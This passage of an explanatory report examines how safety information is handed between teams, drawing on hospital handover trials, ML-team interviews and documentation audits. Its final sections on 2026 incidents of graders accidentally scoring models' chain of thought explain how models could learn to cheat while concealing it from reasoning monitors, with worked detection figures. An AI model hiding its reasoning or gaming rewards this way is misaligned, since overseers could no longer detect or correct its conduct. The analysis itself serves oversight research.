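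The experimenters put the facts on the prepared sheet themselves, and the fictional patients' condition did not change between handovers. The sheet's near-perfect score therefore shows how well a complete and current record works, but not how to get staff to produce one. AHRQ's handbook also cites a study that found errors, including missing allergies and incorrect medication, in 67% of the sheets doctors used in practice to hand patients over to one another. This figure counts sheets with any error, so it cannot be used in the break-even rule as the chance that a record misleads someone about a particular fact.

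### Real handovers with a record at hand

In real hospitals, staff who talk to each other can usually also look at the patient's file. *Completeness of the operating room to intensive care unit handover* (Dusse, Pütz et al., 2021) compared 97 spoken handovers at a German university hospital with the written record, using a list of 55 items. The handovers took 146 seconds on average. Anaesthetists correctly passed on 24% of the documented information when they spoke for less than two minutes, 40% in two to three minutes, and 48% in more than three. The researchers did not control how long the anaesthetists spoke, so the longer handovers may have been more complete partly because more careful doctors gave them.

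The anaesthetists mentioned blood products in 96% of the relevant cases, but long-term medication in only 6%. Dusse and colleagues suggest that the anaesthetists may have omitted facts that their colleagues could easily find in the file. A low completeness score therefore does not prove that information was lost. It may be sensible to use the conversation for unusual matters and leave the rest to the record, but this only works if the receiver reads the file. The anaesthetists always mentioned liver disease, which is rare, but never chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a common lung condition that may require early treatment. In three cases, their account of the operation differed from the written record. A receiver who has both accounts can notice such a conflict and ask which is right.

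A checklist can also stop staff from forgetting a whole case. *Impact of Education on Trauma Patients' Handover Quality* evaluated 52 handover sessions, half before and half after staff received training and a checklist. The share of patients whom nobody handed over fell from 18% to 6%, while the mean handover time rose from 1.22 to 1.58 minutes. In an AI company, the equivalent of a missed patient would be a known failure that nobody mentions to the deployment team.

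The audit *Standardised proformas improve patient handover* reports that a structured form raised the share of data handed over about trauma patients from 73% to 93%. But the auditors counted only what doctors wrote down and did not attend the conversations, so part of the increase may be information that doctors had previously passed on aloud.

### I-PASS and later trials

Fuller handovers are useful mainly if they prevent harm. The best-known study of this is *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, which Starmer and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2014. They introduced a programme called I-PASS for trainee doctors who cared for children at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. The name stands for what a handover should contain:

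- *Illness severity*.
- *Patient summary*.
- *Action list*, the tasks still to do.
- *Situation awareness and contingency plans*, meaning what might go wrong and what to do then.
- *Synthesis by receiver*, in which the person taking over repeats the main points back.

The doctors used this structure in conversation and in a written document. The programme also included communication training, senior doctors who observed handovers and gave feedback, and a campaign to keep the new habits going.

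The study covered 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable adverse events, meaning harm to patients caused by errors, fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100. Unpreventable adverse events hardly changed (3.0 and 2.8 per 100), which makes it less likely that the wards had healthier patients in the second period. Spoken handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals.

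This is good evidence that the whole programme helped, but it cannot show how much the written document contributed. The hospitals introduced all the parts together, and no comparison group received the training without the document or vice versa. Both the written and the spoken handovers became more complete. The reduction in errors could have come mainly from the document, from repeating the main points back, or from trainees taking more care because senior doctors were watching. Because the study compared errors before and after the programme, other changes at the hospitals during the same period could also have contributed.

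An earlier study by Starmer and colleagues at Boston Children's Hospital, published in *JAMA* in 2013, does test one written component separately. Doctors on two wards received training, but only one ward also got a computerised handoff tool. On that ward, omissions from the printed handover document fell significantly in 11 of 14 categories, compared with 2 of 14 on the other ward, so training alone apparently did little to improve the record. This supports having software log routine facts about a model. However, this comparison covered only how complete the documents were, so it does not show how many errors the tool prevented.

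AHRQ's *Making Healthcare Safer IV* reviewed research on structured handovers within hospital units from January 2013 to mid-2024. It found 13 original studies that reported patient outcomes. Only four were randomised trials, and the rest compared results before and after a change. The review reports moderate certainty that I-PASS improves patient safety and low certainty about SBAR, a simpler structure (situation, background, assessment, recommendation). An earlier review of SBAR, which AHRQ summarises, found no benefit in a third of its studies.

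The AHRQ review also cites another review of 28 controlled studies of SBAR. Ten of the studies reported clinical outcomes, but none of those ten measured whether staff had used the method properly or communicated more clearly. So even where patients did better, researchers could not check whether better communication was the reason.

A pilot study in two Iranian hospitals comes closer to isolating the effect of a checklist. In *The impact of a structured handover checklist for intraoperative staff shift changes*, Nasiri, Lotfi and colleagues (2021) observed 120 handovers between operating-room staff who changed shifts during surgery. They observed 60 before training the staff and 60 after. Some of the handovers after training took place with a checklist on the operating-room wall and some without.

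Training without the checklist did not significantly reduce omissions. Scrub staff, who work beside the surgeon with the sterile instruments, left out 15% of the items after training alone and 12.1% with the checklist. For circulating staff, who support the operation from outside the sterile area, the figures were 16.9% and 14%.

Nasiri and colleagues report that both differences are statistically significant, but the differences are only about three percentage points. Individual handovers varied much more, with standard deviations of around 15 to 17 points, and one handover with the checklist omitted 72% of the items. The study was not randomised, and its abstract and results section give different figures for omissions before the training. It is therefore only weak evidence that putting a checklist on the wall adds a little to the effect of training.

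The COPTER-PED trial tested a structure for spoken handovers that did not require a written sheet. Bietke, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover Between Rescue Services and Pediatric Emergency Department*, observed 107 handovers from ambulance crews to staff at a German children's emergency department. After a period of ordinary handovers, they introduced a protocol called ISOBAR through posters and reminders, without formal training. They then removed these posters and reminders, and later brought them back.

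Between the first and last periods, the amount of key information that crews passed on rose by 22%, while the length of handovers did not change significantly. In interviews 15 minutes after the handover, doctors remembered 16% more key information and nurses about 10% more. The trial's main measure, a score for how efficiently crews conveyed key information, rose significantly when the posters first appeared, but in the last period it was not significantly higher than at the start.

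Following the protocol closely made no measurable difference either. Adherence ranged from 48% to 58% and was highest while the posters were down. Bietke and colleagues conclude that good communication matters more than strict compliance. The posters may have worked by reminding people what to mention, whatever order they used. But the trial could not rule out that staff communicated more carefully because researchers were watching. It did not measure harm to patients.

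### Design documents in software

In some ways, software maintenance is more like AI evaluation than nursing is, because the work takes longer and requires understanding how a complex system behaves. *The Impact of UML Documentation on Software Maintenance* (Arisholm et al., 2006) reports controlled experiments in Norway and Canada in which students changed existing programs. Some students had only the usual material. Others also had diagrams in UML (Unified Modeling Language), a standard notation for the parts of a program and how they interact, and had to keep those diagrams up to date.

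On complex tasks, once students had some practice, the diagrams led to changes that worked correctly more often and were better designed. The diagrams saved no time overall when the researchers counted the time spent updating them. On simpler tasks, updating them could take a lot of time compared with the benefit.

Students working on small programs may not behave like experienced engineers, so Dzidek, Arisholm and Briand tested professional developers on a larger, real system in *A Realistic Empirical Evaluation of the Costs and Benefits of UML in Software Maintenance* (2008). Developers with UML documents scored 54% higher on the correctness of their changes. They also took 14% longer because they had to update the documents, but the difference in time was not statistically significant.

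These results suggest that whether design documents are worth writing depends mainly on the cost of mistakes. An organisation that judged the documents only by hours saved might abandon them, even if they prevented expensive errors. The experiments also bear on Naur's disagreement with Parnas and Clements about how far documents can replace the original team. People without access to the original team did better with good documents than without them. But neither experiment compared using the documents to talking with the original designers, so Naur could still be right that the designers' help is worth more.

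### Experiments in machine learning

Most experiments on documentation in machine learning concern how to get people to write it. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes DocML, a tool the researchers built to work inside the software notebook where a data scientist develops a model. It prompts the developer to complete the sections of a model card, particularly those on ethics, and links parts of the documentation to the code they describe. In a laboratory study, the researchers found that the tool could improve the quality of documentation.

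Prompts of this kind address Parnas and Clements's complaint that programmers write documentation too late. Linking the text to the code also makes it easier to see which statements to review after a change. But a laboratory session is short, and a developer who sees the same reminder every day for a year may learn to dismiss it. The study also did not test whether the documentation helped later users of the model make better decisions.

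Karen Boyd studied how documentation affects its readers in *Datasheets for Datasets Help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021). A datasheet describes how a dataset was created, what it contains and what it is suitable for. Boyd gave engineers a problematic dataset and asked them to think aloud as they worked. Those who also received a datasheet raised ethical issues earlier and more often. Whether engineers notice problems is more relevant to safety handoffs than how many fields were completed, although noticing a problem in an experiment is easier than delaying a product because of it.

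### From patients to models

The medical results apply most directly to short facts that every model handoff should include, such as which checkpoint the evaluators tested. Like a patient's allergies, these facts are already known to someone at the time of the handoff, so a developer has little reason to pass them through several people by speech alone. It would be safer to give each receiver the same record and use the conversation to discuss anything unusual or unclear. The receiver could also repeat the main points back, as in I-PASS. This would show, for example, whether an evaluator took "safeguards off" to mean all the safeguards or only one filter.

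The percentages themselves may not be applied to model handoffs. A patient handover takes minutes, while a model handoff may continue for weeks, with many conversations in which people can correct an omission. But COPTER-PED tested memory after 15 minutes, whereas a deployment team may need a fact about training many months after the handoff. People would probably remember less after that long. A written record would not fade, but it could go out of date, which could not happen in the simulated handovers because the patients never changed.

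A larger difference is that hospitals have an established list of what a handover should contain, and researchers can score a conversation against it. In model development, the most important item may be something nobody has thought to list, such as an unfamiliar behaviour that appeared twice during training. An evaluation team could receive a fully completed form that doesn't mention it. The medical studies provide little evidence about this risk, because researchers who score handovers against a fixed list do not count facts missing from that list.

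Standard forms might even make such omissions more likely. According to an article on nurses' handovers in HealthManagement (2013), standardisation could discourage questions and draw attention away from unusual information. In COPTER-PED, staff asked an average of 1.44 questions per handover when the protocol was first in use, and 2.85 after the posters and reminders had gone. This small piece of evidence is hard to interpret, because the protocol may have answered their questions in advance or made them less inclined to ask. An AI developer could reduce the risk by adding the contingency part of I-PASS to its form, so that the training team has to write down what might go wrong with the model and what worries them, even if they cannot support it with a test.

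Developers could also use the researchers' methods to test their own handoffs. Asking staff how confident they feel would not be enough. Gordon, Grafton-Clarke and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching handover in undergraduate education*, gave 46 healthcare students a two-hour workshop. The share who said they could hand over patients efficiently rose from 35% to 96%, but their average test score, though up from 1.54, was still only 2.61 out of four. It would be better to question the receiving team a week after a handoff, without the training team present, about the checkpoint, the rewards, the safeguards and the known failures. The answers would show which facts had not reached the team, and the developer could then find out whether the record lacked them or nobody had read it.

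## Interviews with machine-learning teams and audits of their documents

In the handover experiments, researchers often gave staff a complete record and measured how well it worked. Interviews with people who build machine-learning systems suggest that such a record often does not exist. Most of these interviews took place between 2019 and 2022, when a typical project was a model that predicted or classified something inside a larger product. They mostly describe practice at companies that were not building the most advanced models. Nobody appears to have published a comparable interview study of handoffs at the leading AI laboratories, so the evidence there consists of a few first-hand accounts and the laboratories' own published documents.

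### Where teams depended on one another

*Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) is based on interviews with 45 practitioners from 28 organisations, from start-ups to large technology companies. About half of the participants worked mainly on machine learning, and the rest included software engineers, managers and operations staff. The researchers wanted to know where data scientists, who build models, have to work with the software engineers who build products around those models. Most of the trouble arose when teams were agreeing on what the model should do, obtaining training data, or integrating the model into the product.

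| Point of contact | How the 28 organisations divided the work | What teams often left unwritten |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 built the model first, 13 started from a product, and two developed both in parallel. | What the model was for, and any requirement other than accuracy and data security |
| Training data | 13 used data from inside the organisation, 11 used public data or hired a firm to collect or label it, and in seven the product team supplied it. Some did more than one of these. | What the data meant, what quality the model team expected, and when a source changed |
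| Integration | In 18 the model team also deployed the model, in four it handed code or model files to the product team, in five a single team did everything, and one had a separate deployment team. | Which inputs the model expected, how its builders had tested it, and who would test the whole product |

Model teams often received some data and a request to predict something accurately, with little explanation of the product. One team did not know where the model would be used, so it could not decide which data were relevant. Only two participants from model teams had received any requirements on fairness, and few had received limits on response time or memory. Daft and Lengel would call this equivocality, because the teams had not agreed on the question. The two organisations that developed model and product in parallel reported fewer problems, since their data scientists could reject unrealistic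 requirements early, but two are too few to show that this arrangement works better in general.

Participants complained most about training data. The people who built the model had usually not collected the data, and the documentation was almost never enough for them to understand the data. Staff knew the missing details but had not written them down. One participant wanted a week or two with somebody who knew the data, because a data scientist without constant contact would misunderstand something and build on the mistake.

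This supports informal communication, but conversation sometimes failed too. Model teams that hired outside firms to collect data often explained their requirements only in conversation, and the data collectors did not understand the project well enough to meet them. Written specifications did not always help either. Several labelling companies working from the same specification disagreed widely about the labels because it was not clear enough.

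Many model teams also lacked the power to get better information. One team asked its company's data warehouse staff for data, but the staff would not spend time on the request because the project's effect on profits was hard to measure. Elsewhere, the owners of a data source changed it without telling the teams that used it. An evaluation team could be in a similar position if the training team has its own deadline, and a better form will not help the evaluators if nobody has to fill it in.

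Even ordinary words caused misunderstandings at integration. Data scientists may call a model's accuracy its "performance", which many software engineers take to mean response time. Two teams in one organisation discovered only late in the project that they had different assumptions about the model's inputs. Participants in several organisations said that their model teams had no systematic way of testing models, and other teams trusted a model less when they could not see its test results. Only 11 of the 28 organisations collected any data from the system in use. Four participants depended on the product team to tell them about problems.

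These findings do not show how often handoffs fail, because Nahar and colleagues asked about difficulties. In several organisations they could interview only one person, so they heard only one side. Ten participants later commented on a draft of the findings and broadly agreed with it. The researchers suggest a more formal written agreement where the relationship between teams is distant, for example because they work for different companies. This applies to evaluation partners, who can't ask a colleague in person when something is unclear.

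### Information that did not reach its user

The study of mismatch by Lewis and colleagues lists the missing information in more detail. Its 140 examples of mismatch involved 232 pieces of information that somebody should have shared. Grace Lewis worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

| Subject of the missing information | Share of the 232 pieces | Most frequent gaps |
|---|---|---|
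| Trained model | 36% | Test cases and test data; a specification of the model |
| Operating environment | 16% | Logs, measurements and user feedback |
| Task and purpose | 15% | Business goals; how to judge whether the model works |
| Raw data | 10% | How, when and where someone collected the data; what the fields mean |
| Development environment | 9% | Programming languages and tools; specifications of connected components |
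| Data in operation | 8% | Statistics to compare with the training data |
| Training data | 6% | How someone had prepared it from the raw data |

Some of the information that teams handed over was inadequate. Engineers found that the test data they received from data scientists often left out faulty or unusual inputs. The data could also require an exact answer from a model when a range of answers would have been acceptable.

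In a follow-up survey, 31 people, including 15 of those interviewed, rated how important it was to share each kind of information. All 16 data scientists and eight of the ten software engineers considered evaluation results important or very important. Fourteen of the data scientists and all ten engineers said the same of test cases. Each group was slightly more likely to value the information it needed for its own work.

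The ratings also did not match the problems that had occurred in practice. Records of how the model behaved in use received the most "not important" ratings, although the interviews had produced 20 examples of harm caused by missing records of this kind. The version of the training data was the lowest-rated item overall, which surprised Lewis and colleagues because anyone repairing or retraining a model would seem to need it. Few operations staff took part, and most interviewees could not name an operations person on their team when asked. A company that lets only its model builders decide what belongs in a handoff record may therefore leave out facts that the people who run the model will need.

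Busquim, Villamizar and colleagues (2024), in *On the Interaction between Software Engineers and Data Scientists*, studied a team building a system that proposes settlements for simple legal disputes in Rio de Janeiro. They interviewed two of the team's six software engineers and both of its data scientists. The two groups got on well, shared a group chat and readily answered each other's questions. Yet they planned their work separately, and the engineers described the model as a "black box".

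The software engineers documented the model's input data, and the data scientists documented its output. A converter between the rest of the system and the model changed the data into the format the model expected, but it was poorly documented. Dividing the documentation by team had left a gap at the boundary, where each team most needed to understand the other's work.

The original design was well documented, but the team did not properly record or announce later changes. One engineer said they discovered changes when parts of the system stopped working. The group chat could not prevent this, because people are unlikely to ask about a change they have no reason to suspect.

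The project also shows how much it matters whether people can find a record. One data scientist used early reports to learn about the project when he joined. A software engineer who joined midway did not know that useful documents existed and learned by asking colleagues. Once, the team needed meeting minutes to prove that it had made certain decisions. Four interviews are too few to show how common such experiences are, but in terms of the break-even rule, the same documents were much more likely to reach one new colleague than the other on this small team.

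### Talk, chat and tickets

Engineers who keep models running have more regular handoffs. In *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers at different companies, recruited in 2021 and 2022. The engineers relied on routine conversation and supplemented it with Slack, tickets and incident reports. A *ticket* is an entry in a shared list that describes a problem or task and tracks its progress.

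The engineers saw advantages in informal contact. Two described how conversations on Slack had led to successful ideas for improving a model. Another company invited data scientists and subject experts to the same meetings, so that the experts did not just label data and hand it over. Speed mattered a great deal, and one manager considered the rate of experimentation the most important measure of performance. Another engineer used to blame laziness when model developers ignored good software practice, but came to think that such discipline conflicts with the agility that exploration requires.

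Once a model was in use, several companies handled problems more formally. One engineer at a time was *on call*, meaning responsible for handling any failure, usually for a week or two. This engineer opened a ticket for each problem and, at the end of the shift, wrote a report on the main ones and how the team had fixed them. This is perhaps the closest equivalent in machine learning to a nurse's end-of-shift handover.

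However, a written report did not prepare newcomers for the next shift. New engineers at one company panicked during their first two rotations because automatic monitors produced so many false alarms that the engineers did not know where to look. The company had them accompany an experienced colleague until they recognised the patterns. An engineer elsewhere estimated that 90% of alerts needed no immediate action. Recognising the other 10% seems to depend largely on tacit knowledge, so the first company's decision to pair newcomers with experienced colleagues was sensible.

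When a model made mistakes, engineers often added a rule to correct or block its output because retraining would have taken too long. These rules accumulated, and one engineer thought it too risky to remove them even after the model had improved, since this might cause unforeseen failures elsewhere. Similarly, if a team deploying a large language model does not know why an earlier colleague added a safety filter, it may keep one that is useless or remove one that is still needed.

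Many of the engineers Shankar and colleagues interviewed maintained models they had not built, and some models at one company were six or seven years old. A chat thread may be an unreliable record over that many years. Shankar and colleagues do not report how often chat or tickets lost important information.

### Why people do not write things down

In the summer of 2020, Heger, Marquis and colleagues interviewed 14 people on four teams at one large technology company for *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022). They interviewed each person twice, and between the interviews asked them to complete a 15-page form with 51 questions about a dataset they had used. The questions came from *Datasheets for Datasets*, a widely known documentation template.

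Chang and Custis (2022), in *Understanding Implementation Challenges in Machine Learning Documentation*, interviewed 24 practitioners. Twelve worked for companies that sell AI platforms, eight for large technology companies and four for consultancies. All of them worked on documentation in some way, so the sample probably over-represents organisations that take it seriously.

The simplest explanation in both studies is that people gain little from writing documentation. One of Heger and colleagues' participants explained that their job was to ship products, then said, "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork." Some engineers in the other study said that documentation did not count towards their performance reviews or promotion, and a start-up founder called it a "luxury".

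Documentation also takes longer than managers may realise. One data scientist told Chang and Custis about having to ask several people to establish a single fact about one feature of the data, and rerunning calculations just to describe the results. Several engineers found it hard to switch between programming and writing, and their managers or clients often set aside no time for documentation. Gathering facts at the end of a project is even harder when the people who knew them have moved on.

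Writers also do not know who will read the record. Participants in Heger and colleagues' study mostly judged documentation by whether it was enough for themselves. They left technical terms undefined, and one said that their team had never thought of writing for outsiders who could not ask questions. Participants in the other study did not know how much detail to include, because nobody would read a document that was too long, and one that was too short might leave out the model's limitations.

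Short answers can make a form look more informative than it is. One participant answered only "Yes" to the datasheet question about whether, and how, older versions of a dataset will remain available. Someone checking for blank fields would count that question as complete, but a colleague who needed an older version would still have to find the author.

Writers also have good reason to doubt that anybody will read their documentation. One participant in Heger and colleagues' study said that most people glance at the team's wiki and then arrange a meeting to ask their questions. This can become a cycle in which colleagues ask because the documents are poor, and the author sees little point in improving documents that nobody reads. The same participant still thought that good documentation would benefit its author, because colleagues would interrupt less.

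Many of the data scientists considered code the best documentation. They worried that a separate text would go out of date, whereas the code shows the steps that actually produced the data. This view is reasonable for facts about processing, but code seldom explains why its author chose one method over another or which uses of the data would be unsafe.

Templates also caused trouble when they did not fit the work. *Datasheets for Datasets* was designed for fixed collections of data, but ten of Heger and colleagues' 14 participants chose data that arrived continuously. They were unsure which moment to describe, and some did not know what counted as one dataset when a collection combined several others. AI developers would have a similar problem if a form asked about "the model" while the training team was producing new checkpoints every few days. Some of the frustration may reflect the study's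 method, because it used the full list of questions, which *Datasheets for Datasets* recommends adapting. Nine of Chang and Custis's 24 participants used public templates and found them a helpful start. One had to shorten a template because it had too many questions, some of them hard to answer.

Both groups found it especially hard to predict harm or misuse. Five of Heger and colleagues' participants answered some version of "no" to the datasheet question about whether there were tasks for which the dataset should not be used, and others mentioned only restrictions set by policies or regulations. Another question was whether anything about the data could affect future uses or lead to harm. One participant called it too broad, and another said that they could not predict the future. Developers that add the contingency section of I-PASS to their model handoffs could have the same problem,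 because a training team required to write down what might go wrong could simply write "nothing known". An evaluator may learn more by then discussing the answer with the team.

Chang and Custis collected several practices that participants said had helped. Some companies required documentation before a product review, or made it a task in the project plan. One company organised its meetings around written documents, so authors knew that colleagues from other teams would ask about their work. Other participants kept rough notes every day and tidied them at the end of a stage. At another company, business analysts wrote requirements for developers, and testers then checked the developers' work. Developers could not continue if the requirements were badly written, so analysts soon learned of the problem.

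These practices give the author a deadline and, in the last case, a known reader. Chang and Custis did not test how well the practices worked, and a compulsory form might produce more one-word answers. Participants in Heger and colleagues' study asked for as much automation as possible, but the researchers point out that this conflicts with making people think about their data. An AI developer could avoid part of the conflict by automating only the routine facts and leaving people to write about limitations and doubts, perhaps with prompts like DocML's.

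### First-hand accounts of OpenAI

Calvin French-Owen's memoir, *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), is one of the few detailed accounts of how people communicate inside a leading laboratory. He joined the company in May 2024, helped launch its coding agent Codex, and left about a year later. He wrote that "everything, and I mean everything, runs on Slack", and he received about ten emails in his time there. He found Slack workable if people managed their channels and notifications, and very distracting otherwise. Senior executives regularly joined the discussions.

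French-Owen admired the speed this way of working allowed. His team of about 17 people built and released Codex in seven weeks. When they needed experienced engineers from the ChatGPT team, they asked its managers and had two the next day, without waiting for the next round of quarterly planning. Thompson would call this mutual adjustment, and it suited a small, senior group whose members could see at once what the others were doing. French-Owen believes the launch would have failed without those particular people, so another team might not get the same results from using Slack the same way.

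OpenAI's informality also led to duplicated work. Before Codex launched, three or four prototypes of it existed inside the company, and French-Owen saw about half a dozen software libraries that did similar jobs. The team doing the work usually made the technical decisions, without a central planning committee. Some duplication may be worthwhile when nobody knows which idea will succeed. It becomes more dangerous if teams are also unaware of each other's safety findings, although French-Owen does not say that this happened.

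A company that uses chat for everything can still restrict information internally. OpenAI had several Slack workspaces with different permissions, and French-Owen could not tell people in detail what he was working on. He regularly saw news about the company in the press before the company announced it to staff. An evaluator who finds nothing about a training problem on Slack may conclude that none occurred, even though staff discussed it in a channel the evaluator could not see.

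French-Owen thought OpenAI took safety more seriously than its critics assume. He said many people worked on it, mainly on practical risks such as abuse, biological weapons and self-harm. He added that most of this work was unpublished and that the company should publish more. His account may be favourable partly because he left on good terms and might want to return. It comes from one person on the product side and does not describe how training and evaluation teams shared information. The company has also grown a lot since he left, so its habits may have changed.

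A more recent *Fortune* article, *When OpenAI employees have a problem, they email this special address* (Forlini, 2026), reports that OpenAI expected to have more than 8,000 employees by the end of 2026. Staff can email an internal address beginning with "friction@" about anything that slows them down. Company leaders decide which reports to act on, and sometimes the chief executive, Sam Altman, or the president, Greg Brockman, intervenes. The whole company gets a monthly Slack update on what has happened to the reported problems.

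A former employee praised the system because anybody could bring a problem directly to the people with the power to solve it. Unlike in ordinary conversation, the sender writes the problem down and the company reports on progress. In principle, a similar channel would help an evaluator who cannot get an answer from the training team. But the examples in Forlini's report concern matters such as parking and credits for using OpenAI's models, and none involves a safety handoff.

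A former team leader who had received dozens of these reports described them as highly disruptive. The sender thinks the problem is urgent, but the team that has to solve it may already be overworked. Once Altman and Brockman agreed with a complaint, the responsible team was more or less told to "shut up and do it", according to this person. This may be a good way to get a broken tool repaired, but it is a poor way to settle a disagreement when the team causing the delay has a sound reason that the sender does not know.

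That risk matters for safety because some delays are intentional. Fidji Simo, the executive who expanded the process, said that companies become bureaucratic through "one unnecessary meeting, one extra approval, one small frustration at a time". A product team may see an evaluation that blocks a release, or a request to document a checkpoint, as one of those extra approvals. Forlini does not report that OpenAI removed any safety check in this way. To prevent such a removal, whoever reviews the complaints needs to know why the check exists, which is another reason to write down the reasons for decisions.

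### Audits of public documents

Researchers can study published documents on a much larger scale than they can interview staff. *What's Documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. About 74% had a completed section on training, but only about 17% had one on limitations, about 15% on evaluation and about 2% on environmental impact.

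These figures are now dated, and they cover models from individuals and small groups as well as large companies. They are consistent with the interviews, in which people found questions about limitations and misuse hardest to answer. Liang and colleagues also added detailed cards to 42 popular models and observed a moderate rise in downloads. Writing a public card may thus bring some reward, which writing an internal handoff note usually does not.

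The *2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored major companies on 100 indicators of what they tell the public. The average score was about 40, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each. Companies disclosed least about training data, the computing power used in training, and the use and effects of their models after release. The lower average does not prove that each company became more secretive, because the 2025 edition added new indicators and companies.

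The index measures disclosure to outsiders, so it cannot show that IBM's evaluation team knows far more about a model's training than xAI's does. A company may leave something out of a public document because a competitor could copy it or an attacker could exploit it, even though everyone on the evaluation team has the full record. METR, for example, received material from OpenAI that was not in the company's system cards. French-Owen's remark about unpublished safety work also suggests that public documents understate what staff know.

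A complete public document can make the handoff between teams look better than it was. Companies usually publish a system card when they release a model, after the evaluators have done most of their work. If someone collected the facts about training from several teams in the last week before publication, the card would be accurate even though the evaluators had designed their tests without those facts. Publishing documentation to meet a legal duty would not reveal this unless the company also had to record when each team received the information.

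Public documents are better evidence when they contain an error. If a developer corrects a card because one of its own staff knew something the authors did not, the correction shows that the information had not reached the authors from within the company. It does not show whether anyone had written the information down or whether the authors had asked the right person. To find out, an auditor would need the internal records, the dates on which people opened them, and interviews with both teams.

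## Incidents in which facts about training were lost

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that they had accidentally let graders read their models' chain of thought during training. A *grader* is software, often another language model, that assesses a model's work and sets its reward. For a time, neither company knew this had happened. The disclosures mainly describe technical faults and contain little about what staff told one another.

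### Why scoring weakens the evidence

Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that earns a high reward more common. Suppose a model cheats on a programming task and mentions this in its chain of thought. A grader that can read the chain of thought may give it a low score. The model can avoid the low score by no longer cheating, or by cheating without mentioning it. If it learns to stop mentioning it, its chain of thought will look better but it will still cheat. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives this risk as the company's reason for trying to keep the chain of thought out of the reward.

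Suppose a model cheats on 100 of 1,000 tasks and mentions it in 90 of those cases. A monitor that flags every task where the model mentions cheating, and no others, passes 910 tasks, of which 10, or about 1%, involve cheating. If training has taught the model to mention only 45 of the 100 cases, the monitor passes 955 tasks, of which 55, or nearly 6%, involve cheating.

This would be a loss, because such monitors can work well. In one training run at OpenAI, a monitor that read the model's reasoning was very successful at flagging attempts to get around the tests in programming tasks. The model found two ways to cheat during the run that affected nearly all the training environments.

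Evaluators may also need to know about other training settings. Golechha, Black and Bloom, who work at the British government's AI institute, compared two training runs in which a model learned to cheat despite instructions not to. One run included a *KL penalty*, which discourages a model from moving too far from its earlier behaviour. The model's reasoning did not match its actions in that run, but it did in the run without the penalty. Two runs are little evidence, but they suggest that telling an evaluator that nobody scored the chain of thought may not be enough.

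### Accidental scoring at OpenAI

OpenAI made its disclosure in May 2026 in the post *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (CoT means chain of thought, and RL means reinforcement learning). The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the graders involved scored 1.5% of training episodes (single attempts at a task). OpenAI found the problem by building a system that automatically detects such scoring and running it on past training runs.

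Redwood Research, an organisation that studies AI safety, saw an early draft and published its own assessment. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, OpenAI had three reasons to think the scoring had done little damage:

- Graders that could read the reasoning gave much the same scores as graders that could not. The two kinds agreed about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly.
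- OpenAI's measure of how easily a monitor can read a model stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on this measure, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.
- In separate experiments, OpenAI deliberately scored the chain of thought and found that the properties it studied did not change. All but one of these experiments involved more scored samples than any of the released models.

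Redwood mostly agreed with OpenAI. Its reviewer estimated that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused. The remaining concern was mainly about effects too small or too specific for OpenAI's methods to detect. For example, graders with slightly different instructions might disagree 3% of the time anyway, so comparing them could easily miss an effect of 1%.

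In Redwood's hypothetical example, the model wrote that it wanted power in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader lowered the score only in those cases. The model might learn to leave out such statements while its reasoning stayed the same in every other way, and OpenAI's measure would then show no change. Redwood calculates that these cases make up 1.5 in 10,000 of all episodes, but the correct figure is 1.5 in 100,000 (0.1% of 1.5%). The argument still holds because the training run may have been very large. If it covered ten trillion tokens, as Redwood guesses it might have, the smaller share would still be 150 million tokens. OpenAI has not published the run's actual size, which is commercially sensitive.

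Redwood thought there was perhaps a 3% chance that the scoring had made the models hide worrying goals in this way. If it had, Redwood thought monitors would probably still notice most attempts to do harm. The greater loss would be of evidence about what the models were like, and later models trained on their outputs might inherit the same habit. Redwood also warned against focusing only on accidental scoring, because rewards for final answers can affect the reasoning too, and this could matter more than the small share of episodes that OpenAI disclosed.

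The draft lacked facts that Redwood needed to judge some of the main claims, and OpenAI added answers to Redwood's most important questions before publishing. METR's questions to Anthropic had a similar effect. However, Redwood said the final post would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of choosing evidence selectively.

OpenAI reports that graders in its training scored models' reasoning, which they were supposed to exclude, and that it discovered this by searching past runs. The people who tested and monitored the models may therefore not have known about the scoring. The search also implies that OpenAI had kept enough data from those runs to recover the fact. If so, the information was in storage, but nobody had looked for it until then. It is unclear whether the engineers who set up the graders knew about the requirement to exclude the reasoning, or whether anyone on another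 team had asked.

Outsiders also could not tell whether OpenAI was keeping the chain of thought out of its rewards. Earlier in 2026, Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* had praised OpenAI for apparently doing so. Redwood had heard that some OpenAI staff were working hard on this, which may well have been true but did not prove that every grader followed the rule.

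### Repeated errors at Anthropic

Anthropic has disclosed several cases of its own. Redwood lists the table's first three cases. The figure in the last row is less certain because it comes from a news item on Webull, a trading platform, about a later Anthropic report.

| Models | What happened | Share of training episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Training put pressure on the chain of thought, which Anthropic at first called negligible. | Not published |
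| Claude Opus 4.6 | A technical error exposed the chain of thought, mostly near the end of training. | Less than 0.01% |
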